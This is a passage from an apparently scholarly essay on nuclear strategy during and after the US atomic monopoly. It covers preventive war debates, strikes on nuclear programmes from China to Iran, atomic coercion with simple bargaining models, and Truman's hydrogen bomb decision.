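Suppose the leader in the example cannot tell whether the rival is arming. To keep the peace, it must leave the rival 0.09 today, because even a rival that is not arming could expect that much from war. Peace is worth 0.91 + 0.9 = 1.81 to the leader if there is no programme, but only 0.91 + 0.45 = 1.36 if there is one. War is worth 1.61 in both cases. The leader therefore attacks once it puts the chance of a hidden programme above about 44 per cent, so it will sometimes attack a rival that is probably not arming. Debs and Monteiro use their model to explain the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, after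 which inspectors found no active nuclear weapons programme.

The Soviet bomb program was partly hidden. American officials assumed that Stalin wanted a bomb, but they did not know how far his scientists had got and knew little about where the plants were. They did not learn that he had succeeded until after the first Soviet test.

### Who wanted to attack the Soviet Union

Quester's *Nuclear monopoly* (2000) sets out the case that a preventive war fought with crude atomic bombs could have prevented a later war in which both sides used hydrogen bombs. *A-Bomb Monopoly and Centenary*, Blackwell's review of the book, lists the advocates Quester considers, including Winston Churchill, General Groves, Leo Szilard, John von Neumann, Bertrand Russell, the Air Force general Curtis LeMay and a secretary of the navy. Some wanted an attack, some an ultimatum, and some only the right to strike when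 an enemy seemed ready to attack.

Groves wrote in a January 1946 memorandum that if Americans were truly realistic, they would not let any foreign power make atomic weapons unless it was a firm ally, and would destroy any other power's ability to make them before it became a threat. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) reports similar views among serving officers. Admiral Ralph Ofstie, a senior adviser on the 1946 atomic tests at Bikini, strongly advocated a preventive war fought largely with nuclear weapons in a secret memorandum to the Navy's General Board.

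The board that evaluated the Bikini tests argued in its final report, in December 1947, that offensive measures would be the only generally effective defence against atomic attack and that the United States should revise its ideas about what counted as aggression. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, bracketed these paragraphs before sending the report to Truman and told him the decision was political and therefore his. A covering letter from James Forrestal, the secretary of defense, described a possible law that would make it the president's duty to order atomic "retaliation" to prevent an atomic attack.

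If building the means to attack counts as aggression, there is no difference between pre-emptive and preventive war. General Orvil Anderson argued in a survey of the bombing of Japan that an enemy commits an act of war when it builds a force intended to destroy America, so destroying that force early is defensive. His reasoning would have justified going to war with an enemy for building a bomb factory.

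Russell's position is harder to establish. He first made his proposal in October 1945, before the Soviet Union had rejected any American plan for atomic energy, and he repeated versions of it for several years. Perkins (1994) distinguishes two claims Russell might have been making: that the West should wage war on the Soviet Union soon, or that it should do so only if the Soviets refused international control of atomic energy. Perkins thinks Russell made the second claim. Blitz, in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, denies that Russell was advocating preventive war at all, arguing that he recommended a threat meant to avoid war.

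The two scholars differ mostly about what to call Russell's position. Perkins wrote in a later exchange that he does not much care about the name, so long as people understand that Russell wanted the West to fight if the Soviets rejected controls under threat of war. Blackwell also reports that Russell would have been prepared to carry out the threat. The evidence therefore supports the view that Russell was serious about the ultimatum, but not that he called for a surprise attack.

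Russell made the confusion worse himself. When a BBC interviewer asked him in 1959 whether he had advocated preventive war against Soviet Russia, he replied, according to The Spectator (1996), "It's entirely true, and I don't repent of it." People had also understood him that way at the time. According to Bone, the Cambridge University Labour Club voted 28 to 8 in November 1950 to condemn his recent statements on the desirability of a preventive war.

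By comparison, the evidence that von Neumann pressed for an attack while only the United States had the bomb is weak. People usually quote a remark from his February 1957 obituary in *Life* magazine: if someone proposed bombing the Soviets tomorrow, he would ask why not today, and if today at five o'clock, why not at one. His hostility to the Soviet Union is well documented, but the quotation is second-hand, and writers usually date it to 1950, after the American monopoly had ended.

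### How Truman's government answered

Truman rejected the idea in public and in private. He later wrote in his memoirs, which Gentile quotes, "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." On 25 August 1950, two months into the Korean War, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews said in Boston that the United States should be willing to pay "even the price of instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace". The State Department disowned the speech. A few days later General Anderson, who now ran the Air War College, recommended preventive war in an interview, and the Air Force chief of staff removed him from his post. On 1 September Truman told the nation that the United States did not believe in aggression or preventive war.

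By then his advisers had also rejected preventive war in writing. In early 1950 Paul Nitze, who ran policy planning at the State Department, led a small team that wrote the strategy document NSC-68. The chapter *NSC-68* in the biography *America's Cold Warrior* notes that Nitze thought war considerably more likely than he had the previous autumn. Even so, the document rejected a deliberate attack, arguing that an atomic blow alone would not make the Kremlin surrender or stop Soviet forces from dominating most of Europe and Asia. It also argued that most Americans would find such an attack unacceptable, and that victory would do little to win the contest of ideas. But if a Soviet attack was on its way, NSC-68 held that American forces should try to strike before it landed.

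Gentile warns against reading the later doctrine of deterrence back into these years. Officers in the late 1940s planned to win a war by destroying Soviet industry, and many thought that hitting first would help. But in their official plans they assumed that the Soviet Union would start the war, so the plans are evidence of how the United States would have fought, not of an intention to attack.

### What an attack could have achieved

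The number of American atomic bombs was one of the best-kept secrets in Washington, and published counts still differ. Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen, who track nuclear arsenals for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, gave one set of figures in 2006 and a lower set in 2010.

| Year | Bombs, 2006 count | Bombs, 2010 count |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 6 | 2 |
| 1946 | 11 | 9 |
| 1947 | 32 | 13 |
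| 1948 | 110 | 50 |
| 1949 | 235 | 170 |
| 1950 | 369 | 299 |

Battle (2026), in *Atomic Cowboys*, puts the US stockpile in June 1948 at barely fifty bombs, which agrees with the lower series. By either count, the United States had few bombs for most of its atomic monopoly and built most of its early arsenal just as the monopoly was ending.

In 1947, Battle writes, the Strategic Air Command had only 22 B-29 bombers that could carry an atomic weapon. The bombs belonged to the civilian Atomic Energy Commission, outside the command's control. The B-29 could not reach some targets and return, so Air Force leaders quietly accepted that some crews would fly one-way missions. Many of the photographs and maps in the crews' target folders were out of date. To improve the folders, the Air Force relied heavily on interviews with former soldiers in Germany, Austria and Japan who had fought against the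 Soviet Union.

The war plans required more than these forces could do. Pincher, drafted in 1946, called for a rapid air offensive, and an Air Force plan based on it gave priority to 17 cities with two thirds of Soviet oil production. Broiler, which the Joint Chiefs approved in November 1947, called for dropping 34 atomic bombs on 24 cities, including seven bombs on Moscow. The planners assumed that at least 100 bombs would be available, because the commission had not told them the real number.

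Even a successful bombing campaign might not have won the war. In May 1949 a committee under the Air Force general Hubert Harmon reported on what would happen if the bombers reached 70 Soviet cities. According to Gentile's summary, the committee expected the attack to destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry, but also to confirm Soviet propaganda about the United States and perhaps make the population more willing to fight. It estimated 2.7 million deaths. The Soviet Union had lost about ten times as many people in the war against Germany and had gone on fighting. Holloway notes that the next emergency plan, Offtackle, included the committee's conclusion that such an attack would not defeat the Soviet Union.

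If winning meant stopping the Soviet Union from ever becoming a nuclear power, then in the model's terms the leader's chance of winning was far below 0.9. That would have required either surrender and occupation or repeated attacks on whatever the Soviets rebuilt. According to Blackwell, Quester himself judges that a preventive war would have been much less than a permanent solution.

### Why the United States held back

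Weakness accounts for much of the American restraint before 1949, but it cannot be the whole explanation. By 1950 the United States had some 300 bombs and the Soviet Union only a few, yet Truman still refused to start a preventive war. The historian Marc Trachtenberg, in *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988–89), shows that government interest in preventive action was greater after the American nuclear monopoly ended than during it. In a September 1953 memorandum, President Eisenhower wondered whether duty to future generations might require starting a war at the best available moment. His administration formally ruled out preventive war the next year.

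The American military was also weak partly because Truman chose to keep it small. In 1948 the services asked for $29 billion for fiscal year 1950, but he sent Congress a defence budget of $14.24 billion. Battle writes that Truman feared a build-up would look like rearmament and provoke the Soviets. Truman would hardly have limited spending this much if he had been waiting for enough bombs to attack.

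The Soviet army was a stronger deterrent than any American shortage, because it could retaliate against Western Europe. By Battle's figures, the Soviet Union had 175 divisions in 1948 and Eastern Europe had another 75, against fewer than 20 Western European and American ones. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista argued in 1982 that these estimates were misleading, since many Soviet divisions existed largely on paper. But Truman's officials believed them, and expected in their war plans to lose most of the continent within weeks. That made the cost of war very large. In the model, peace is preferable if war costs just under a fifth of one period's prize, and Western Europe was a large part of the prize.

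Others give more weight to principle. Quester argues, in Blackwell's words, that a liberal democracy could not "in cold blood" have started a war of mass destruction. Scott Silverstone's *Preventive War and American Democracy* (2007) argues that a widely shared norm against striking first kept leaders from treating it as an option. Nina Tannenwald's *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) traces a separate objection, to nuclear weapons themselves, that was only beginning to form in these years. On 10 August 1945 Truman barred further atomic bombings without his express order, telling his cabinet that the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible.

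These objections had limits. The same government had burned dozens of Japanese cities and planned to bomb Soviet ones if war came, so its firmest rule was against starting the war. Rejecting an attack on principle is also easier when the attack would not have worked anyway. NSC-68 gave both moral and practical reasons, and the text does not show whether either would have been enough alone.

Many officials also thought they had plenty of time, as the forecasts by Groves and the CIA suggested. This helps to explain why so few treated 1947 or 1948 as a last chance to attack. If this belief held them back, calls for preventive war should have increased once the Soviet test proved the forecasts wrong. They did, although the Korean War, which began within a year of the test, also contributed to the increase.

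These explanations overlap in time. The United States had too few bombs to exploit its nuclear monopoly, and by the time it had enough, the Soviet Union had some too. Up to 1949, the United States seems to have held back mostly because it feared losing Europe in a war that bombing could not end. Principle probably mattered more afterwards, when the American arsenal was growing quickly and a president had to refuse people who thought time was running out to attack.

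### Striking the programme instead of the country

Later leaders, with better intelligence and more accurate weapons, could try to destroy a rival's nuclear plants without fighting the whole country. An attacker loses far less in such a strike than in a war but also gains less, because the rival survives and can start again.

The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme in 1963 and 1964. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson reconstruct the debate in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000). Kennedy feared a Chinese bomb, and in July 1963 he had his envoy Averell Harriman sound out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about action against it, but Khrushchev showed no interest. Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, then argued that a small Chinese arsenal would hardly change the balance of power, while an attack would do serious political damage and probably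 only delay the programme. In September 1964 Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its bomb on 16 October.

Powell's rule fits this decision well. The United States had thousands of warheads by then, so the expected shift in power was small compared with the losses a war would bring. A strike could also easily have gone wrong, because American analysts had misjudged which plants mattered most. They had expected a plutonium bomb, but fallout from the test showed that China had used enriched uranium.

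By contrast, Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor, a French-built facility near Baghdad that had not yet started operating, on 7 June 1981. Israel was the only state in the region with nuclear weapons, though it has never officially admitted having them. The raid removed one possible source of plutonium. But Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), which draws on Iraqi sources, finds that Iraq's nuclear effort had been drifting before the attack, without a firm decision to build a weapon. The reactor was poorly suited to making bomb material in secret, and French technicians and international inspectors would have monitored it.

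After Israel bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein ordered a secret weapons programme based on enriching uranium, with far more people and money than before. It had made considerable progress by 1991, when the Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended it. Braut-Hegghammer concludes that the attack delayed Iraq in the short run but increased the long-run danger. The attack also led Iraq to replace a programme that outsiders could see with one that was hidden from them. However, nobody can know what Saddam would have done with a working reactor, and he had shown an interest in weapons before 1981.

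Iran's nuclear programme was much larger when Israel attacked it on 13 June 2025. On 22 June the United States dropped 14 of its heaviest bunker-busting bombs on the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz, and hit a third site at Isfahan with missiles. Estimates of how long the attacks had delayed the programme varied. A leaked preliminary assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency put the delay at a few months, while the Pentagon said in July that it was one to two years. Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, thought Iran could be enriching some uranium again within months. Part of the disagreement was about what to measure, since rebuilding an industry takes much longer than making one bomb from material that survived.

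The fate of Iran's enriched uranium was more uncertain. The agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent when the attack began, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. Iran then suspended cooperation with the inspectors, and in November 2025 the agency reported that it had been unable to verify the stock since June. By Debs and Monteiro's reasoning, being unable to monitor a programme makes another attack more tempting. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, but in a wider war whose aims went well beyond its nuclear plants.

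## Making threats from a position of superiority

Truman's refusal to start a preventive war left open whether the bomb could win concessions in peacetime. James Byrnes, his secretary of state, thought it could, and in September 1945 he went to London to try.

### What makes a threat work

A leader that wants a rival to give something up must be able to hurt it, and the rival must believe that the leader would do so. The rival must also prefer meeting the demand to risking the punishment. It also needs some assurance that it will be safe if it complies, which people who make threats tend to forget. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling, who coined the word "compellence", pointed out that a threat to shoot a man if he takes another step is useful only if he believes he can save himself by standing still.

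A short formula can express these conditions. Suppose that carrying out the threat would cost the rival an amount *D*. Let *q* be the chance that this happens if the rival refuses the demand, and *r* the chance that it happens even if the rival gives in. The rival should then concede anything that costs it less than

(*q* − *r*) × *D*.

Suppose an attack would do 100 units of damage to the rival, and the chance of attack is 5 per cent if the rival refuses a demand and 1 per cent if it concedes. The rival should then concede anything worth less than 4 units. A weapon twice as destructive raises that to 8, as long as the two chances stay the same. But if the chance of attack is 5 per cent either way, the rival gains nothing by conceding, however destructive the weapon is.

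Atomic bombs made *D* enormous, but their destructiveness can also make *q* smaller. *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (Sechser and Fuhrmann, 2013) argues that nuclear weapons are not useful for conquest and that punishing an opponent with them would also hurt the user. A bomb can destroy a disputed city but cannot occupy it. A government that used one to win a border dispute could expect sanctions, new alliances against it and more states building bombs. It might accept those consequences to survive an invasion, so the same arsenal can deter an attack and still be nearly useless for demanding a province. *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (Ruiz and Preble, 2026) accuses believers in nuclear superiority of ignoring this difference.

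A monopoly can also make *r* larger, because a rival that gives in once still faces a leader who has the only bombs and may make another demand. This is the commitment problem with the roles reversed, since here nobody can enforce the leader's promise to demand nothing more.

### Atomic diplomacy in 1945

The best-known account of American atomic threats is *Atomic Diplomacy* (1965) by the historian Gar Alperovitz. He argued that Truman put off meeting Stalin until the bomb was ready to test, that the United States bombed Japan largely to impress the Soviet Union, and that the bomb then led American officials to take a harder line in Eastern Europe. Some of his evidence is strong. In May 1945 Stimson called the bomb a "master card" in his diary and worried about negotiating without it. Other historians, such as Barton Bernstein, accept that officials hoped for a diplomatic advantage but regard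 it as a bonus rather than the main reason for bombing Japan.

Whatever the Americans intended, Stalin gave way twice in August 1945. After the United States and Britain objected to the coming elections in Soviet-occupied Bulgaria, the authorities there postponed them at the last moment. Stalin also called off a landing on the Japanese island of Hokkaido after Truman refused him an occupation zone there. The bomb may have influenced both decisions, but he gave up little in either case. Bulgaria's elections went ahead in November with a single, communist-dominated list of candidates.

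Byrnes hoped to use the London meeting of foreign ministers, which opened on 11 September, to get more representative governments in Romania and Bulgaria. Stimson had noted a week earlier that Byrnes was counting on having the bomb "in his pocket". But Byrnes never made a threat. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, raised the subject himself by asking whether Byrnes had an atomic bomb in his pocket. Molotov laughed when Byrnes replied that southerners carried their artillery there and that he would bring it out if Molotov did not stop stalling.

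Molotov was willing to bargain on some points until Stalin ordered him to hold firm, and the meeting broke up on 2 October without agreement. Nobody believed that the United States would bomb Moscow over the membership of the Romanian cabinet, so *q* was close to zero. The demand was also heavy, since Romania had joined the German invasion of the Soviet Union four years earlier and Stalin wanted obedient governments on his border.

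### How Stalin answered

David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) explains Stalin's firmness as a deliberate policy. Stalin expected the Americans to use their atomic monopoly to extract concessions, and he thought yielding would bring more demands. He therefore had his diplomats behave as if the bomb did not impress them. In September 1946 he told the journalist Alexander Werth that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with "weak nerves" and could not decide a war.

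In private Stalin took the bomb very seriously. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, he put his security chief, Lavrenti Beria, in charge of a committee to build one, with first claim on the country's resources. The following January he told Igor Kurchatov, the programme's scientific head, to work on a large scale and not to look for cheap methods.

Beria's committee already existed three weeks before the London meeting, so Hiroshima was enough to prompt the Soviet crash programme, and Byrnes's diplomacy cannot have caused it. More tactful diplomacy in London would probably not have slowed the Soviet bomb, although it might have made Stalin more willing to bargain over other issues. Holloway concludes that the monopoly made Stalin more careful about using force, for fear of starting a war, but also less willing to compromise, for fear of looking weak. The United States therefore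 gained some deterrence but lost some of the cooperation it was trying to compel.

Alperovitz and Holloway disagree less than they seem to, because Alperovitz mostly explains what American officials wanted from the bomb, while Holloway explains how Stalin reacted. Byrnes could well have meant to use the bomb to pressure the Soviets and found that this did not work. When he met Molotov and Stalin again in Moscow that December, he settled for token changes to the Romanian and Bulgarian governments, and the Soviets agreed to support a United Nations commission on atomic energy.

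### Iran in 1946 and Berlin in 1948

People sometimes cite Iran as the case where an atomic threat worked. Soviet and British troops had occupied the country in 1941 and promised to leave within six months of the end of the war, which meant by 2 March 1946. The British left on time, but the Soviets stayed and protected a separatist government in the north-western province of Azerbaijan. The United States protested, and Iran complained to the United Nations Security Council. Late in March Moscow announced that its troops would leave, and they had gone by early May.

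In 1952 Truman told reporters that he had sent Stalin an ultimatum over Iran, and the White House corrected him the same day. Even so, in 1980 *Time* magazine printed Senator Henry Jackson's claim that Truman had given Andrei Gromyko 48 hours to withdraw Soviet troops or face the bomb. Nobody has found a record of such a threat, and the political scientist James Thorpe had called the ultimatum a myth in 1978. The Soviets also had another reason to leave. Iran's prime minister, Ahmad Qavam, had offered them a share in a joint oil company, which the Iranian parliament rejected in 1947, after the troops had left. Stalin may have had the bomb in mind, but the oil offer explains the withdrawal at least as well.

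The Soviets made the demands in the Berlin crisis of 1948, although they did not yet have an atomic bomb. On 24 June they cut the roads and railways to the city's western sectors. *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, a chapter by the political scientist Paul Avey, describes this as the first direct military confrontation between the two powers. Stalin could have waited until he had a bomb, but the western allies were merging their zones of Germany and had just introduced a new currency. According to McCauley, in *Cold War 1949–1953*, Stalin felt sure the allies would have to leave Berlin because his advisers had not imagined that aircraft could supply it.

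The blockade was also a fairly safe way to challenge a nuclear power. In *Tempting Fate*, Avey (2019) argues that states without nuclear weapons can confront states that have them by limiting the conflict, so that the drawbacks of a nuclear strike would outweigh its benefits. Soviet troops did not attack the western garrisons or shoot down the supply planes, so the Americans would have had to fire first to open the roads.

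In July Truman sent some sixty B-29 bombers to Britain. The B-29 was the type that had bombed Hiroshima, and newspapers took them to be atomic bombers, but none had the modifications needed to carry an atomic bomb. That same month Truman refused to hand the bombs over to the armed forces. Soviet intelligence may have known that the bombers were a bluff, because its agent Donald Maclean worked at the British embassy in Washington.

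Stalin kept up the Berlin blockade for another ten months and lifted it in May 1949, after the airlift had defeated it. The American bombers evidently did not compel him to open the roads. They may have deterred him from attacking the airlift, though nobody can show that he would have attacked it without them. The atomic monopoly had also contributed to American weakness on the ground. Freedman and Michaels (2019), in *Strategy for an Atomic Monopoly*, observe that it allowed the United States to avoid hard choices about military policy. When the blockade began, the United States had too few troops in Germany to force a way through.

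### Counting threats and crises

A handful of episodes cannot settle whether nuclear superiority helps in general, so political scientists have compared larger numbers of disputes. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann's chapter *Standoffs* (2017) uses Sechser's *Militarized Compellent Threats* dataset of 210 demands that states backed with a threat of force between 1918 and 2001. *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (Kroenig 2013) instead uses the International Crisis Behavior database to study crises between nuclear-armed states. Kyle Beardsley and Victor Asal used the same database in 2009 to study crises with at least one nuclear state. In *Compelling with the Bomb* (2024), Downes and Glaser looked only for demands that a state backed with an open or implied nuclear threat, and found very few.

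| Study | Cases | Result | Share with a nuclear threat behind a demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sechser and Fuhrmann | 242 pairs of challenger and target | Nuclear challengers succeed 20% of the time, others 32% | 12% of those with a nuclear challenger |
| Beardsley and Asal | 79 pairs in 36 crises | Nuclear states tend to prevail over non-nuclear ones | 6% |
| Kroenig | 52 pairs in 20 crises | The side with more weapons wins more often | 17% |
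| Downes and Glaser | 10 threats in 9 cases | 3 plausible successes | All |

Sechser and Fuhrmann found that threats succeeded 16 per cent of the time when only the challenger had nuclear weapons, against 33 per cent in all other cases. Once they allow for conventional strength, the stakes and other factors, the remaining gap between nuclear and other challengers could easily be due to chance. They therefore claim only that they found no sign that nuclear weapons help, not that the weapons make threats less effective.

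Kroenig reaches the opposite conclusion partly because he counts different events. Only about 15 per cent of the crises in his database contain a coercive threat. In 1964 American aircraft carried Belgian paratroopers to the Congo to rescue hostages, and the Soviet Union denounced the operation. The database lists this as an American victory and a Soviet defeat, although neither government had demanded anything of the other. Kroenig argues that nuclear weapons affect how much risk governments will run even if nobody mentions them, so a study limited to open threats misses much of the weapons' influence.

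Success is just as hard to define. In 1990 the United States and its allies told Iraq to leave Kuwait, and when Iraq refused, they drove it out by force. Many studies count that as a win, but Sechser and Fuhrmann are surely right to count it as a failed threat, since the purpose of a threat is to get one's way without a war. They also count the Soviet threats against Britain and France during the Suez crisis of 1956 as successes because both countries withdrew from the canal. Downes and Glaser count them as failures because they think the two countries very probably withdrew for other reasons.

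Kroenig's finding also depends heavily on the design of the analysis. A reanalysis, *Survivability Not Superiority*, calls it "extremely unrobust" and finds too little evidence that superiority affects the outcome. His 52 pairs come from only 20 crises, so they provide far fewer than 52 independent tests. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) suggests that such results are bound to be fragile because nuclear crises differ too much in kind for one rule to cover them.

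Neither side of this debate has much direct evidence about the atomic monopoly. Kroenig's crises all involve two nuclear powers, so none comes from before August 1949. Sechser and Fuhrmann's lists of threats by nuclear-armed states include no American threat before 1961. Avey is more useful because he studies confrontations in which only one side had nuclear weapons. Between 1945 and 2010, there were 16 wars between a state with nuclear weapons and one without, and 19 between states that had none. These counts show that having the only nuclear weapons in a dispute often fails to make the other side give way. They do not show which kind of pair is more likely to fight, since far more pairs of states have no nuclear weapons.

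### Threats that nobody has to make

Success rates can also mislead because stronger states may ask for more. Suppose two states are quarrelling over territory worth 1. The challenger would win a war with probability *p*, at a cost to itself of 0.1. A war would cost the target an amount *c* between 0 and 0.4, with every value equally likely, and only the target knows what it is. The target can expect 1 − *p* − *c* from fighting, so it will concede any share up to *p* + *c*. If the challenger demands *p* + *y*, the target gives in with probability 1 − *y*/0.4, and the challenger can expect

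(*p* + *y*) × (1 − *y*/0.4) + (*p* − 0.1) × *y*/0.4 = *p* + 0.75*y* − 2.5*y*².

The challenger's expected payoff is largest when the share of territory it demands exceeds its probability of winning, *p*, by *y* = 0.15, whatever the value of *p*. A challenger with a 30 per cent chance of winning should therefore demand 45 per cent of the territory, and one with a 70 per cent chance should demand 85 per cent. Both threats succeed 62.5 per cent of the time. Greater strength nearly doubles what the challenger can get, but a comparison of success rates alone would miss this.

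Sechser and Fuhrmann tested whether nuclear states take on harder disputes. They found that 51 per cent of nuclear states' demands concerned territory or leadership, which they treat as high stakes, compared with 72 per cent for other states. This suggests they do not, but the evidence is not conclusive, because a demand for a border post and a demand for a province both count as territory. A reviewer in H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15* pointed out that states facing dangerous enemies are more likely to build nuclear weapons, so their threats may fail for reasons that have nothing to do with the weapons.

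The weaker side may also give in before anyone threatens it, and a list of threats will omit such cases. Downes and Glaser doubt that this happens often. They argue that a government that fears a nuclear threat can usually wait to see whether one comes and concede then, and they know of no large concession made in advance. Stalin's retreats over Bulgaria and Hokkaido may be small examples, since the Americans got what they wanted without mentioning the bomb.

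### Turning a lead into concessions

In *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* (June 2026), Downes and Glaser say they think a threat's success depends in large part on whether the target expected it. A rival that knows about the leader's weapons and enters a dispute anyway has already decided that the issue is worth the danger, so reminding it of the weapons adds nothing. The leader has to show that it cares more about the issue than the rival had supposed, which may not be true. But if the threat comes as a surprise, the rival has to reconsider, and a large advantage in weapons can then make it concede.

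One cited example of a surprise is Japan's surrender in August 1945, after Truman had warned that more atomic bombs would follow the one on Hiroshima. Even this case is uncertain, because the Soviet Union declared war on Japan in the same week and historians still argue about whether that or the bombs mattered more. The United States could also use the advantage of surprise only once. By the time Byrnes reached London, every government knew about the bomb, and Stalin had already decided how to treat it.

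The best-known success of a superior nuclear power, in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, was partly a trade. The United States had far more warheads than the Soviet Union and put its forces on their second-highest level of alert. But Kennedy's main demand was only that the Soviet Union remove its weapons from Cuba. In return he promised not to invade the island and secretly agreed to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. Downes and Glaser judge that both sides got some of what they wanted.

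A rival can take back most concessions once it has caught up, so a leader would do best to demand something lasting, above all that the rival abandon its own programme. But in the formula this is the hardest demand to make attractive, because a rival that gives up its programme loses its best protection against later threats. That raises *r* for as long as the leader keeps its weapons, and the leader's assurances are unlikely to offset this.

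## Extending the lead

On 5 October 1949, twelve days after Truman announced the Soviet test, Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, proposed that the United States build a hydrogen bomb, then known as the Super. He wanted a "quantum jump", with an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project if necessary, and wrote that this was "the way to stay ahead". McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson, quotes the memorandum in The New York Review of Books (1982).

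A leader can extend its lead without attacking or threatening anyone. Supporters of this approach usually argue that the rival will build the next system anyway, so the leader can only decide who has it first. They add that a long lead protects a government that has misjudged its rival, as the United States had just done, and strengthens its position in negotiations. Opponents reply that the rival learns from each step what is possible and often how to do it. They also warn that the leader may be worse off when both sides have the new system than when neither did.

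The choice depends on what would happen if the leader held back. Let *G* be its gain from each year in which it alone has the new system, *S* its loss from each year in which only the rival has it, and *B* its loss from each year in which both do, all compared with years in which neither does. Suppose that holding back would cost the leader *f* years of having the system alone, give the rival *s* years of having it alone, and postpone by *t* years the day when both have it. The leader should go ahead if

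*G* × *f* + *S* × *s* > *B* × *t*.

Strauss's side assumed that *t* was close to zero. Restraint makes the most sense if the leader has a lot to lose once both sides have the system, and if *t* is long, as it would be if the rival also held back.

### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

An atomic bomb releases energy by splitting heavy atoms, while a hydrogen bomb does it by fusing light ones. Fusion takes heat so extreme that an atomic bomb has to supply it. In the autumn of 1949 nobody knew how to make a hydrogen bomb work. The commission asked its scientific advisers, led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, whether to start an all-out effort to build one.

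The General Advisory Committee (1949) reported on 30 October that a concerted effort to build the hydrogen bomb had a better than even chance of succeeding within five years. Once designers could ignite the fuel, which was cheap, they could make the explosion as large as they liked by adding more. The eight members present nevertheless agreed that it would be wrong to commit the country to an all-out effort at that moment.

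Six of them, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, wanted the United States to renounce the Super unconditionally. They thought it might become "a weapon of genocide". They hoped to set an example but did not rely on the Soviet Union to follow it. If the Soviets built a Super and used it, they argued, the United States could retaliate with comparable effect using its large stock of atomic bombs.

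The figures in the majority's statement show how far that was true. The majority expected the Super to release 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as an atomic bomb but to devastate only 20 to 100 times the area. The blast radius grows roughly with the cube root of the energy, so the area grows with the two-thirds power, and a bomb with 1,000 times the energy devastates about 100 times the area. At that ratio, the whole American stockpile of 1949, some 170 to 235 bombs, could devastate about as much ground as two of the largest Supers. But a reprisal does not have to devastate as much ground as the attack, and the stockpile passed a thousand bombs by 1953, so this argument became stronger with time.

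The other two members, Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi, called the Super "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" but tied American restraint to a proposal that the president invite all nations to pledge not to develop it. They thought the United States would very probably detect another country's test even without inspectors. Galison and Bernstein (1989) report in *In Any Light* that Fermi reluctantly accepted that the United States would have to build the weapon if the Soviets did. Galison and Bernstein also find that few of the scientists were consistent. Oppenheimer and Conant had supported work on the Super, despite some doubts, from early 1947 until shortly before they condemned it.

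The committee proposed extending the American lead in atomic weapons while leaving another kind of weapon undeveloped. It called for more bomb material, atomic weapons suited to the battlefield, and work on "boosting", which uses a little fusion fuel to make an atomic bomb more efficient.

### Truman's decision

Three of the five commissioners, including the chairman, David Lilienthal, opposed the Super. In a memorandum printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, the commissioners told Truman that they could not finally settle the question. Truman appointed Lilienthal, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson to advise him. Acheson talked to Oppenheimer and Conant but could not see why American restraint would make Stalin hold back. The Joint Chiefs of Staff told Truman that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union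 alone to have the weapon.

The three advisers brought their recommendation to Truman in a seven-minute meeting on 31 January 1950. He asked whether the Russians could build a hydrogen bomb. They all nodded, and he said that in that case the United States had no choice. That afternoon he announced that work would continue on all forms of atomic weapon, including the hydrogen bomb.

Truman asked whether the Soviets could build a hydrogen bomb, but not whether an American programme would make them build one sooner or whether they might agree not to build one. Almost nobody could press those points because the debate was secret. Even George Kennan, who headed the State Department's planning staff, did not know how many atomic bombs his country had.

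### Whether a test ban was a missed chance

Bundy thinks that Truman chose correctly between the options he had, but that his advisers should have given him another. The United States could have proposed to the Soviet Union that neither country test a thermonuclear device. Nobody could trust a design without testing it, and aircraft and instruments outside Soviet territory could detect a large explosion, as they had detected the first Soviet atomic test. The ban would therefore not have needed inspectors, whom Stalin would never have accepted, and each side could have continued theoretical work in case the other broke its word.

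Such a ban could prevent the weapon from being created only if it came before the first successful test. Vannevar Bush understood this and urged Acheson early in 1952 to seek one, but by then the American programme had too much momentum. On 1 November the United States exploded its first two-stage device, Mike, with the force of ten million tons of TNT. Bundy faults both governments for never raising the idea with each other, though he does not claim that Stalin would have agreed to a ban.

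Herbert York, a physicist who had directed the weapons laboratory at Livermore, went further than Bundy. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, he argues that the United States could safely have held back even if the Soviets had not. He imagines two alternative histories in which the United States follows the committee's advice until the Soviets test a partly thermonuclear bomb in August 1953, and then makes an all-out effort. In the worst plausible case, the Soviets test a true hydrogen bomb in November 1955, as they really did, and the United States does so by April 1956 at the latest. York says a delay of a few months would not have mattered, because countries take years to turn a prototype into an arsenal. The United States would also have had a very large atomic bomb, which it tested in November 1952 with a yield of 500,000 tons of TNT.

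By the formula, though, York's worst case shows that restraint would have done almost no harm, but not that it would have done any good. The United States would have given up three years as the only country with the weapon. This would have delayed the day when both countries had it by five months at most, and during those months only the Soviets would have had it. If sole Soviet possession is at least as bad as both countries having the weapon, restraint cannot bring a net benefit.

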